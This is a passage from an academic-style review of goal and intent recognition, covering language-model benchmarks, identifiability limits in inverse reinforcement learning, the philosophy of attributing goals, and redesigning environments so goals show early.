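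The results were different when the agent wasted four actions and the recogniser saw only half of the trace. In the blocks domain, the probability-based measure found the true goal in five of ten problems, while the simple total found it in nine. The better measure therefore depends partly on how erratic the agent is, which the observer may not know.

Practising takes more computation than running a planner for each goal, but the program can do it in advance. The learned values describe how a program in a simulator would reach the goal, so this method, like the cost-based ones, assumes that the observed agent acts similarly.

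Each new goal also requires more training. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, try to reduce this by transferring what the recogniser has learned about old goals to new ones, and show that this is feasible in a navigation domain. Recent work still typically gives the recogniser a list of candidate goals. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) describes a recogniser that infers which team each agent belongs to and what goal each team has, but it takes the possible teams and goals as input.

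### Language models on classical benchmarks

Language models have learned from vast amounts of text, so they might recognise goals without extra training. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) compared four models with the landmark method. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and smaller, open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B.

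Each prompt contained the complete domain model, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no solved examples. The language model had to give every candidate goal a probability, list the goal or goals with the highest probability, and then explain its reasoning. Because the prompts included the domain model, the test doesn't show whether language models can recognise goals without a hand-written one.

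The table gives averages over 429 problems at each level of partial visibility and 163 problems in which the whole plan was visible.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% seen | Accuracy, 50% seen | Accuracy, 100% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
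| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

An answer counts as accurate if the true goal is among the goals tied for first place. A recogniser that always returned all 20 candidates would therefore be 100% accurate. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned, so the same recogniser would have a precision of 5%.

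The correction changes the comparison when few actions are visible. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS was much more accurate than the landmark method but less precise, returning 4.9 goals on average compared with 1.3. With the whole plan visible, GPT-OSS was slightly less accurate but more precise, which makes it competitive there, although it took over 90 seconds per problem and the landmark method took 2.5 seconds.

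The averages also hide large differences between the four domains. This table gives the accuracy when the recogniser saw the whole plan.

| Domain | Candidate goals, on average | Actions in the plan, on average | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student on a campus | 2 | 5 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 20 | 15 | 100% | 99% | 77% | 41% |
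| Delivering packages by truck | 7 | 22 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 46% |
| Robots moving containers in a dock | 7 | 52 | 93% | 93% | 54% | 25% |

Recognition should be easy in these cases, because the recogniser only has to work out what state the actions lead to and check which candidate goal is true in it. GPT-4o's failures, and many of GPT-5.4's, therefore probably come from not keeping track of how the situation changes.

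### Prior knowledge or evidence?

Gusmão and colleagues reason that a model relying only on its prior knowledge of a domain will be about equally accurate however many actions it sees. They conclude that GPT-4o works this way, since its accuracy was about 44% both with a tenth of the actions and with all of them. Its accuracy was lower, at 32% to 38%, when it saw a share of the actions between those two.

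GPT-4o's explanations support part of this conclusion. They often mentioned relevant evidence, but the model then gave scores that did not reflect it. One explanation claimed that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. The model also tended to favour the first goal on the list. But it is hard to see what prior knowledge could help a model choose among 20 arbitrary stacks of lettered blocks. The explanations suggest a cruder method of looking for candidates that mention the same blocks as the observed actions.

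GPT-5.4 reasoned better but often settled on an answer too early. In one problem it worked out that two of the three visible actions had put P on A, and chose the only candidate that included this fact. In another it saw every action and still derived the wrong stack of ten blocks. GPT-OSS usually worked out which facts were true after the observed actions and counted how many of them each candidate contained. This works well with a complete trace, but with a partial one the model can mistake an intermediate arrangement for the final one.

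The prompt may have caused some of these errors, because it didn't mention that actions could be missing. GPT-OSS once gave every candidate the same score because the listed actions seemed impossible to carry out in sequence. Qwen 3.5 sometimes refused to answer for the same reason and often returned nothing, so its low scores reflect missing answers as well as poor inference.

The explanations are also weak evidence of how the models chose their scores, because the prompt required the scores first. This order may have put some models at a disadvantage. GPT-OSS generated six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4 in the tests with partial traces, and probably did most of its reasoning before giving any scores. Gusmão and colleagues argue that the order didn't cause GPT-4o's poor results, but they leave testing a prompt that asks for the reasoning first to future work. They also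 suggest replacing the familiar names of objects and actions with meaningless ones to show more directly how much the models depend on prior knowledge.

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments. Stronger models have since come out, but there seem to be no published results for them on these problems, so the figures are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

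### Finding goals that a user did not mention

A language model can also try to infer a goal without a list of candidates. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies users who tell a machine only some of their goals. In its example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the person's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

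The test for such hidden goals used 500 generated planning problems in five domains. The user had about four goals on average, and the robot knew about two of them. The user also had false beliefs about the initial state. Each language model received the domain model, the robot's goals, the true initial state, the initial state the user believed to be true, and the user's plan for reaching all the goals. It then had to name every goal. An answer counted as correct only if it included all the hidden goals and nothing extra.

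The researchers used two versions of the question. In the vague version, they said that the user's goals might differ from the specified ones. In the specific version, they said that the robot's goals were a subset of the user's and that some goals might be unachievable. In a further experiment, each model first generated questions about the user's goals, and another language model with access to those goals answered them. The table gives the share of correct answers for the two models that completed most of the problems.

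| Domain | Gemma 4, vague | Gemma 4, specific | Gemma 4, vague with answers | Qwen 3.5-27B, vague | Qwen 3.5-27B, specific | Qwen 3.5-27B, vague with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 16% | 55% | 27% | 22% | 35% |
| Making children's snacks | 24% | 20% | 32% | 25% | 21% | 22% |
| Delivering packages by truck | 32% | 16% | 42% | 45% | 33% | 45% |
| Planetary rovers | 29% | 29% | 39% | 56% | 49% | 52% |
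| Satellites | 8% | 3% | 9% | 15% | 7% | 16% |

The specific question gave the models more information but never did better than the vague one, and it halved Gemma's score in the delivery domain. A result from a single prompt is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a language model infers goals. The two versions differ in several phrases, so the results don't show which one mattered. Once the models had answers to their questions, the wording changed the scores by at most four percentage points.

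No model asked a question unless the researchers told it to, though the original prompts called for an answer. Asking questions helped Gemma in every domain but made little difference to Qwen except in the blocks domain. The simulated user often listed the goals outright, so the gains don't show that the models became better at inferring them. The user also sometimes gave false information. After receiving the user's replies, Qwen added incorrect goals to 36% of its answers, up from 11%.

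Some of these problems may not have a single correct answer, because a plan doesn't always show which of its effects are goals and which are side effects. If the plan is to drive a truck to a depot and unload a package there, the user may want both the truck and the package at the depot, or only the package.

### What a person still has to supply

Learning can remove the need to write a domain model by hand, but only if something else provides the same information. A simulator contains the rules of the agent's world, even if the recogniser never reads them. Labelled traces show the behaviour that results from those rules, but someone must know the agent's goal to label each trace. Chiari and colleagues knew the goals because they had given them to the planner. When the agents are people, a researcher can often assign them a task or ask what they are trying to do.

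An opaque agent's goal is the label the observer wants to find out. The observer could train a recogniser on agents whose goals are known and then apply it to the opaque one. This would work if the opaque agent pursued its goals in a similar way to the others. If it didn't, the recogniser would probably still return a familiar goal, perhaps with high confidence. For example, it might label a robot that keeps hitting a glass door as trying to reach the next room, because every robot in its training data that moved that way was doing so. The observer would not discover this mistake by checking the recogniser's accuracy on the training robots.

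## Does behaviour determine a goal at all?

More traces of the same kind would not explain why the robot keeps hitting a glass door. Even an observer who knew the robot's entire policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, might not be able to tell what its goal is, because agents with different goals can have the same policy.

### Many reward functions for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied agents that behave optimally. Even when the observer knows such an agent's whole policy, many reward functions usually fit it. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule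 excludes the zero reward, but it provides no evidence that the agent has the chosen reward function.

Some of the remaining differences are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by two. Others change how one would describe the agent. In potential shaping, each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a becomes

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

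Here γ is the discount rate, a number below one by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. Over a whole route these gains and losses cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

Suppose someone lives two steps from a bank, with a square in between, and γ is 0.9. Under reward A, they get 10 points for reaching the bank and nothing otherwise. If their home has a potential of 9, the square 10 and the bank 0, the resulting reward B gives them nothing for walking to the bank or arriving there, but they lose 0.9 points for each step spent waiting at home, 1 for each step waiting in the square and 1.9 for turning back.

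| What the person does | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the bank | 9 | 0 |
| Waits at home for one step, then walks | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Stays at home forever | 0 | −9 |

Each course of action has a total reward nine points lower under B than under A, so the two rewards rank all courses of action the same way. Yet A seems to describe someone who wants to reach the bank, while B seems to describe someone who only dislikes wasting time.

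Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping, and shifting reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The last includes any change to the reward for impossible moves, which makes no difference until those moves become possible. If a new road opens from the person's home directly to the bank, their past behaviour is no evidence of how much they would gain by using it.

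Agents that make mistakes can reveal more about their rewards than perfect ones. An optimal agent shows only which action is best. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent chooses better actions more often but not always, so how often it chooses each action also shows how much better some actions are than others. If the observer knows that an agent behaves in exactly this way, the agent's policy determines how its reward ranks all policies. However, rewards that differ only by potential shaping still produce the same behaviour, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that richer data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing an agent with the same reward in sufficiently different environments helps. All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions.

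### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π perfectly and wants to find the right pair.

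Suppose someone at a fork always takes the road to a bank rather than the road to the woods. At least four pairs of a goal and a way of choosing actions fit this behaviour.

| Description of the agent | Reward for the bank | Reward for the woods | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pursuer | 1 | 0 | Chooses the higher reward |
| Perfect avoider of the opposite | −1 | 0 | Chooses the lower reward |
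| Agent that pursues nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes the road to the bank whatever the rewards |
| Confused walker | 0 | 1 | Wants the higher reward but reads the signpost the wrong way round |

The first three descriptions work for any policy π, however complicated. The perfect pursuer gets 1 point for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The avoider has the same rewards with their signs reversed, and its planner chooses the lowest. The agent that pursues nothing has a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π, so it fits π with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call their proof of this trivial, but it means that behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

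Observing the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the observer already knows what it would do in all of them. If the walker also took the road to the bank after someone swapped the roads, that behaviour would be another part of the policy, and one could build a pair of each kind to fit it.

The same problem affects Bayes' rule. To calculate the likelihood of a policy given a reward function, a recogniser has to add up the probabilities over all the planners the agent might have:

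P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over the planners p.

The likelihood of the observed actions given a goal is undefined without a prior over planners. Cost-based recognition and inverse planning avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance, for example by assuming that the agent prefers low-cost plans.

The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a driver offers to take the walker to the bank or the woods, and the reward for each could be anything from −1 to 1. Whichever place the driver chooses, the walker might value it at −1 and the other at 1, a loss of 2 points. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, or half the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others, which implies that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst case.

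### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Most people would reject the avoider and the agent that pursues nothing as contrived. The obvious way to justify this is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and argue as follows:

1. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore also nearly a program for the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
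2. The pursuer, the avoider and the agent that pursues nothing each need only a few instructions in addition to the policy. Their programs are therefore about as short as any that fit.
3. Any pair can be turned into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back. A sensible pair and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. It is therefore more complex than the contrived ones.

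Someone could invent a programming language in which a single character stood for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fourth step is a conjecture. One of their examples is an experiment in which the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to account for such details. But a complete description of people's behaviour already includes how much they would pay in each case, so the conjecture depends on how much extra information it takes to label some of these payments as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it takes a lot, because judgements about rationality vary between cultures,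 and one person's may change after hearing an argument. They add that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple method.

This argument is plausible but doesn't prove the conjecture. If human brains produce behaviour by something like planning towards goals, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain a sensible pair, which would then be about as simple as the contrived ones. But equal simplicity wouldn't give the observer a reason to choose the sensible pair, and the third step would still apply. The weaker conclusion, that simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite, doesn't depend on the conjecture.

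Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the contrived pairs. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the agent that pursues nothing, because its reward is the simplest possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the pursuer, because its planner is simple. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex also fails, because a contrived pair can describe the agent as a pursuer in half of the states and as pursuing nothing in the other half.

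### Assumptions that would pick out a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the agent's reward or planner, which can't come from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, but the assumptions may not hold for a machine.

The most common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational. This rules out the avoider and the agent that pursues nothing, but it also leads the observer to mistake consistent errors for preferences. Researchers can add particular human biases to the planner, but they have to know which ones to add.

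The planner can also be learned from tasks in which the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward and takes this approach. It cites an earlier study that estimated people's driving skill by treating hitting obstacles as undesirable. Knowing a driver's skill makes it easier to infer what they want on another road, provided they make similar mistakes there.

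Asking people to compare options doesn't avoid the problem, because a choice is also behaviour. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as

attention × (difference in value) + default,

where the default is a tendency to choose an option whatever its value. Suppose someone chooses the first of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1. Each row of this table fits that choice.

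| Value of the first answer minus the second | Attention | Default towards the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 |

The person may think the first answer better, equally good or much worse. Neither more choices of the same kind nor a larger neural network can separate these explanations. If the observer assumes there is no default, the person must think the first answer better, but the size of the difference remains unknown, because a difference of 0.5 with an attention of 2 produces the same choices as a difference of 2 with an attention of 0.5.

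### When the assumed planner is wrong

Such an assumption may be wrong. Skalse and Abate have studied which errors in the assumed planner still allow an observer to infer a sound reward function. Their 2022 results for two common assumptions are as follows.

| Assumption | When the inferred reward has the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is always optimal | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Not guaranteed, even if the assumption is right |
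| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | If it sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If it is Boltzmann-rational, with any amount of noise |

Assuming some noise in the agent's choices is therefore much safer than assuming it chooses perfectly. But under either assumption, the inference fails if the observer is wrong about the agent's discount rate or about how its actions change the world.

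In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small error about the discount rate or the environment's dynamics can lead to a dissimilar reward function. In 2022 they had expected it to lead to a similar one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated.

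Potential shaping explains how this can happen. Suppose the agent's discount rate is 0.90 but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer may infer a reward function that includes a potential of 1,000 for the bank, because this potential cancels out at 0.91 and doesn't affect the fit. At the agent's real rate, it leaves (0.91 − 0.90) × 1,000, or 10 points, for each visit to the bank. The observer could therefore conclude that someone who is indifferent to the bank strongly likes it.

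Small errors in estimating a policy can also lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. If a Boltzmann-rational walker with a noise parameter of 1 values the bank 0.01 points more than the woods, they go to the bank 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if they value the woods more by the same amount. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point could infer the opposite preference.

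These are worst cases. An observer is unlikely to confuse someone who goes to the bank 99% of the time with someone who prefers the woods, at least if both are Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate also suggest that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the errors, as long as the true one is still included. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

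How much an error matters depends on the observer's purpose. A reward function that is wrong about what a skilled driver wants can still be used to copy the driver if it produces good driving, but not to learn the driver's intentions.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer might give up on finding the agent's real goal and ask only for reliable predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even this has limits when the environment changes. Their basic result makes four assumptions:

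- The agent acts as if it has a causal model of its world, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The observer knows what the agent is maximising, because the data include its utility.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the original environment.
- The observer also knows those probabilities, which requires data on every decision.

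These assumptions are generous because the observer already knows the agent's goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't determine. Only the agent's beliefs about the new environment are unknown.

Bellot and colleagues use the example of a medical AI that chooses between two drugs, here called X and Y, so that as many patients as possible recover. The observer has these data.

| Drug | Healthy blood pressure, recovers | Healthy blood pressure, does not recover | Unhealthy blood pressure, recovers | Unhealthy blood pressure, does not recover |
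|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Y | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a pill that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The data don't show how the 60% of original patients who had unhealthy blood pressure would respond to either drug after taking the pill. According to the AI's model, all of them might recover, or none. Y may therefore not be the better choice, even though every patient with healthy blood pressure recovered on it.

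The expected recovery rate in the AI's model could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80% for X and from 40% to 100% for Y. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match the data perfectly. Y has the higher recovery rate in one model (80% versus 20% for X), while X has the higher rate in the other (80% versus 40% for Y).

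In this simple case, the main theorem implies that the observer can rule out a decision if and only if its highest possible expected utility is below the lowest possible expected utility of some alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and that all of these recovered on Y but only half on X. Then at least 90% of patients would recover on Y, and at most 45% + 10% = 55% on X. An AI that meets the assumptions would not choose X. An agent is therefore more predictable when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

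The observer can rule out more decisions after seeing the agent in several environments or learning part of the causal structure of its world. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the agent's past behaviour does not rule out any preference.

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of recovery as the hospital measures it. If at least 90% of the patients who recover by the hospital's measure also count as healthy by the AI's, past behaviour still limits what the AI might prefer, though less tightly than when the goal is known. If the two measures could be unrelated, the observer can't infer anything from past behaviour about what the AI will choose in the new environment.

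Some of the agent's beliefs are even harder to infer than its next decision. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, in the agent's view, if the agent's model predicts the same utility when a patient's sex or race is different. They prove that no behaviour can show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair. Beliefs about harm are easier to infer, because behaviour sets both a lower and an upper limit on how much harm the agent expects from choosing one decision over another.

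The limits apply to predictions that must hold for every causal model that fits the data, however strange. A doctor who knows that a blood pressure pill is very unlikely to make X better than Y might confidently predict that a competent AI will choose Y. That prediction may well be right, but it relies on the doctor's medical knowledge and on the AI having learned the same medicine.

### Are goals real or attributed?

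If several goals fit all of an agent's behaviour, does the agent really have one of them? The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing a goal or belief to something is justified when it helps people predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes, whether or not anything in a bear's brain resembles that belief.

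Realists hold that what an agent wants is a fact beyond how it behaves. In the tradition of Donald Davidson's 1963 work, a reason for acting is also a cause of the action, so two agents can behave identically for different reasons.

A poker example by Armstrong and Mindermann shows what such a fact might look like. Alice has very strong cards, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

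Anyone who could read the program would know what Alice wanted, even though the call is the same. But this works only if a variable named something like "chance of winning" represents that chance. A brain or neural network has no such labels, so an observer who looks inside it still has to work out what its parts represent.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behavioural nor internal tests can measure goals objectively. Among behavioural tests, they mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that one can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese.

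In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching. The mouse scores zero there on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They also ask how a test could distinguish wanting cheese from wanting this particular piece, wanting to eat it now, or wanting to satisfy hunger. With two mice, each may be reacting to what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical unless the modeller adds assumptions about, for example, whether the mice are competing.

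Tests of a system's internals have different problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, so a test that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence that internal tests fail in general. Both tasks involved sorting artificial data points, which is very different from pursuing a goal, and researchers usually examine a network's activity while it runs instead of its raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also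 say their choice of classifier may explain the result.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual argument is stronger. Any test needs a definition of the goal and a model of the agent, and different choices can give different answers. But the answers aren't arbitrary. The measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler's length, yet two people using the same ruler should get about the same result. Similarly, once someone has specified "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese" as the candidate goals, replacing the piece with another is a fair test between them. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate.

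### What each view leaves standing

On Dennett's view, most of intent recognition remains valid, because a recogniser succeeds if the goals it attributes predict new behaviour well. Plan libraries, planning-based recognition, inverse planning and policy graphs can all meet this standard, as long as they are tested on behaviour they were not built from. The test by Ward and colleagues also remains valid, because it depends on whether an agent would act differently if an outcome were already certain, which is a question about behaviour. Dennett's view does rule out the claim that, when two goals always predict the same actions, one of them is the agent's real goal.

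For a realist, the same methods provide evidence about goals but can't establish them alone. The pursuer and the avoider are then rival hypotheses about what goes on inside the agent, even though their behaviour never differs. To choose between them, the observer has to examine the agent's mechanism or make assumptions based on its origin. This view suits a court, which needs more than a useful description of a driver.

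Rajcic and Søgaard's position is compatible with the standard problem, as long as it is treated as a problem about models. Given a domain model and a list of candidate goals, a recogniser can still find the goal on the list that fits best, but researchers can't claim that its score measures a property the agent has regardless of how it is described. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, where an observer can record features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is.

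The three views differ on what it would mean for the robot to want to reach the next room. Under all three, an observer can stop describing the robot as wanting this if it drives just as readily into a sheet of glass with a brick wall behind it.

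## Does it help to choose the situations in which the agent is observed?

An observer who can arrange an agent's surroundings can create situations in which two goals lead to different actions, instead of waiting for one to come up. For example, an agent that drives into a pane of glass may be trying to reach the next room or to touch a smooth surface. Putting a brick wall behind the glass removes the first possible reason and leaves the second.

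### Making a goal show early

In *Goal Recognition Design* (2014), Keren, Gal and Karpas ask how to change an environment so that any agent acting in it reveals its goal as early as possible. They first measure how long a goal can stay ambiguous. A path is non-distinctive if optimal paths to two or more candidate goals begin with it. The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive path. If the wcd is 4, an observer who sees every step of an optimal agent will know its goal by the fifth step.

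Their example is an airport hall divided into squares. Both gates are four steps up from the entrance, with the domestic gate two steps to the left and the international gate two steps to the right. Passengers can't move diagonally, so each gate is six steps away. A passenger can take four steps straight up before having to turn, which makes the wcd 4. If the airport closes the passage directly ahead of the entrance, passengers have to turn at once and the wcd falls to 0, while each gate is still six steps away.

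Closing a passage further up the hall has a smaller effect but leaves passengers more choice:

| Passage closed | wcd | Shortest routes left to each gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 15 |
| Fourth step straight up | 3 | 14 |
| Third step | 2 | 12 |
| Second step | 1 | 9 |
| First step | 0 | 5 |

A planner can calculate the wcd without listing every route. It plans for two imaginary passengers at once, one for each gate, and counts every step they take together as slightly shorter. This reduction keeps them together for as long as possible but is too small to make a detour worthwhile. In the airport, any reduction below a sixth of a step works. The number of steps before they part is the wcd. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair and takes the highest result.

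Keren and colleagues then search for the smallest set of actions whose removal minimizes the wcd without raising the cost of the optimal plan for any goal. They consider only actions on the paths that currently share the longest stretch, because removing any other action would leave that stretch in place. In tests with a 30-minute limit, the search found an improvement in 47% of problems about moving keys around a grid, 21% of navigation problems, 14% of delivery problems and 9% of word-spelling problems. The search finished in 63% to 95% of problems, depending on the domain, so the time limit explains only some of the failures. If every optimal plan for two goals begins with the same actions, no redesign can separate the goals earlier without raising the optimal plan cost for at least one.

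### What the redesign costs

The rule about route length applies only to the goals on the list. Suppose the designers left off a shop that is directly opposite the entrance, four steps up. Closing the first passage lengthens the walk to the shop to six steps and makes the recogniser's mistake worse. Before the change, someone going to the shop seemed equally likely to be going to either gate. Now they must first step left or right, and the recogniser immediately infers that they are going to the gate on that side.

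*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) points out that whoever controls an environment can also redesign it to make goals harder to recognise, or for purposes unrelated to goal recognition.

### When passengers wander or sensors fail

The original method assumes that agents act optimally, actions always have the expected result, and everyone sees everything. Keren, Gal and Karpas's survey *Goal Recognition Design* (2020) describes what happens when these assumptions fail. The table applies the main extensions it covers to the airport.

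| What changes | Effect in the airport | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers accept detours | Someone willing to walk four extra steps can visit the other gate first | A longer barrier |
| Steps can go wrong | If one step in five goes astray, a step to the right may be an accident | Reduce the expected cost of the journey before the goal shows |
| The observer has blind spots | A passenger can take a step unseen even with the barrier in place | Another sensor beside the entrance |
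| Passengers don't know the whole hall | They may choose a route that suggests the wrong gate | Give them information that changes their route |

Observers can also intervene while the agent is acting. In one method from the survey, the observer asks the agent questions chosen to distinguish between its most likely goals. In another, the observer changes something in the environment to provoke a revealing response. Both methods can avoid a permanent restriction, but the agent may notice them.

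People stray from shortest routes in ways that a fixed allowance for detours doesn't capture well. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, recruited 200 people to play navigation games on 6 by 6 grids. A model that assumed players take a shortest route predicted 71% of their moves in the test data, while a neural network trained on other players' moves predicted 84%. The researchers then used the network to redesign 30 grids and recruited 200 people to play either the originals or one of three redesigned versions. In the grids designed with the network, players with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a Bayesian recogniser could infer a player's goal more accurately from part of the route. This is direct evidence that redesign works with people, but the redesigns could make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares,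 and few airports could make changes on that scale.

### Measuring a reward function with chosen tasks

Choosing the environment can also reveal goals that nobody listed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x of a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, though somewhat less. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y. The observer learns that y is rewarding and gets some information about how its reward compares with that of x.

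Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can create any environment can measure the whole reward function, up to its scale and zero point, in two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. In state s, one action stays there and the other moves to s′. In s′, the same choice works in reverse. The agent's choices show which state has the higher reward. The observer can compare many pairs in one experiment and then compare the winners, as in a knockout tournament. The worst state emerges in the same way from the losers.
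2. Measure every other state against these two. In each state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble, which leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The observer varies p to find the point where the agent switches from staying to gambling. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the state's reward is p.

Suppose the bank is the best state, worth 1, and the woods are the worst, worth 0. If the agent would rather stay in the bakery than take a 50% chance of the bank, but accepts a 75% chance, the bakery is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further experiment halves the range of possible values for the bakery and all the other states at the same time. With eight states, it takes three experiments to find the best state, three to find the worst, and seven to measure the rest to within 0.01. With d states and a permitted error of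 ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

The previous results on passive observation seemed to rule this out. The difference comes from the extra power of the observer and from strong assumptions:

- The agent chooses optimally in every environment, so it must also understand each new one.
- Its reward depends only on the state it arrives in, and is the same in every environment.
- The observer sees the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never visits.
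- The observer can make any action lead to any state with any probability.

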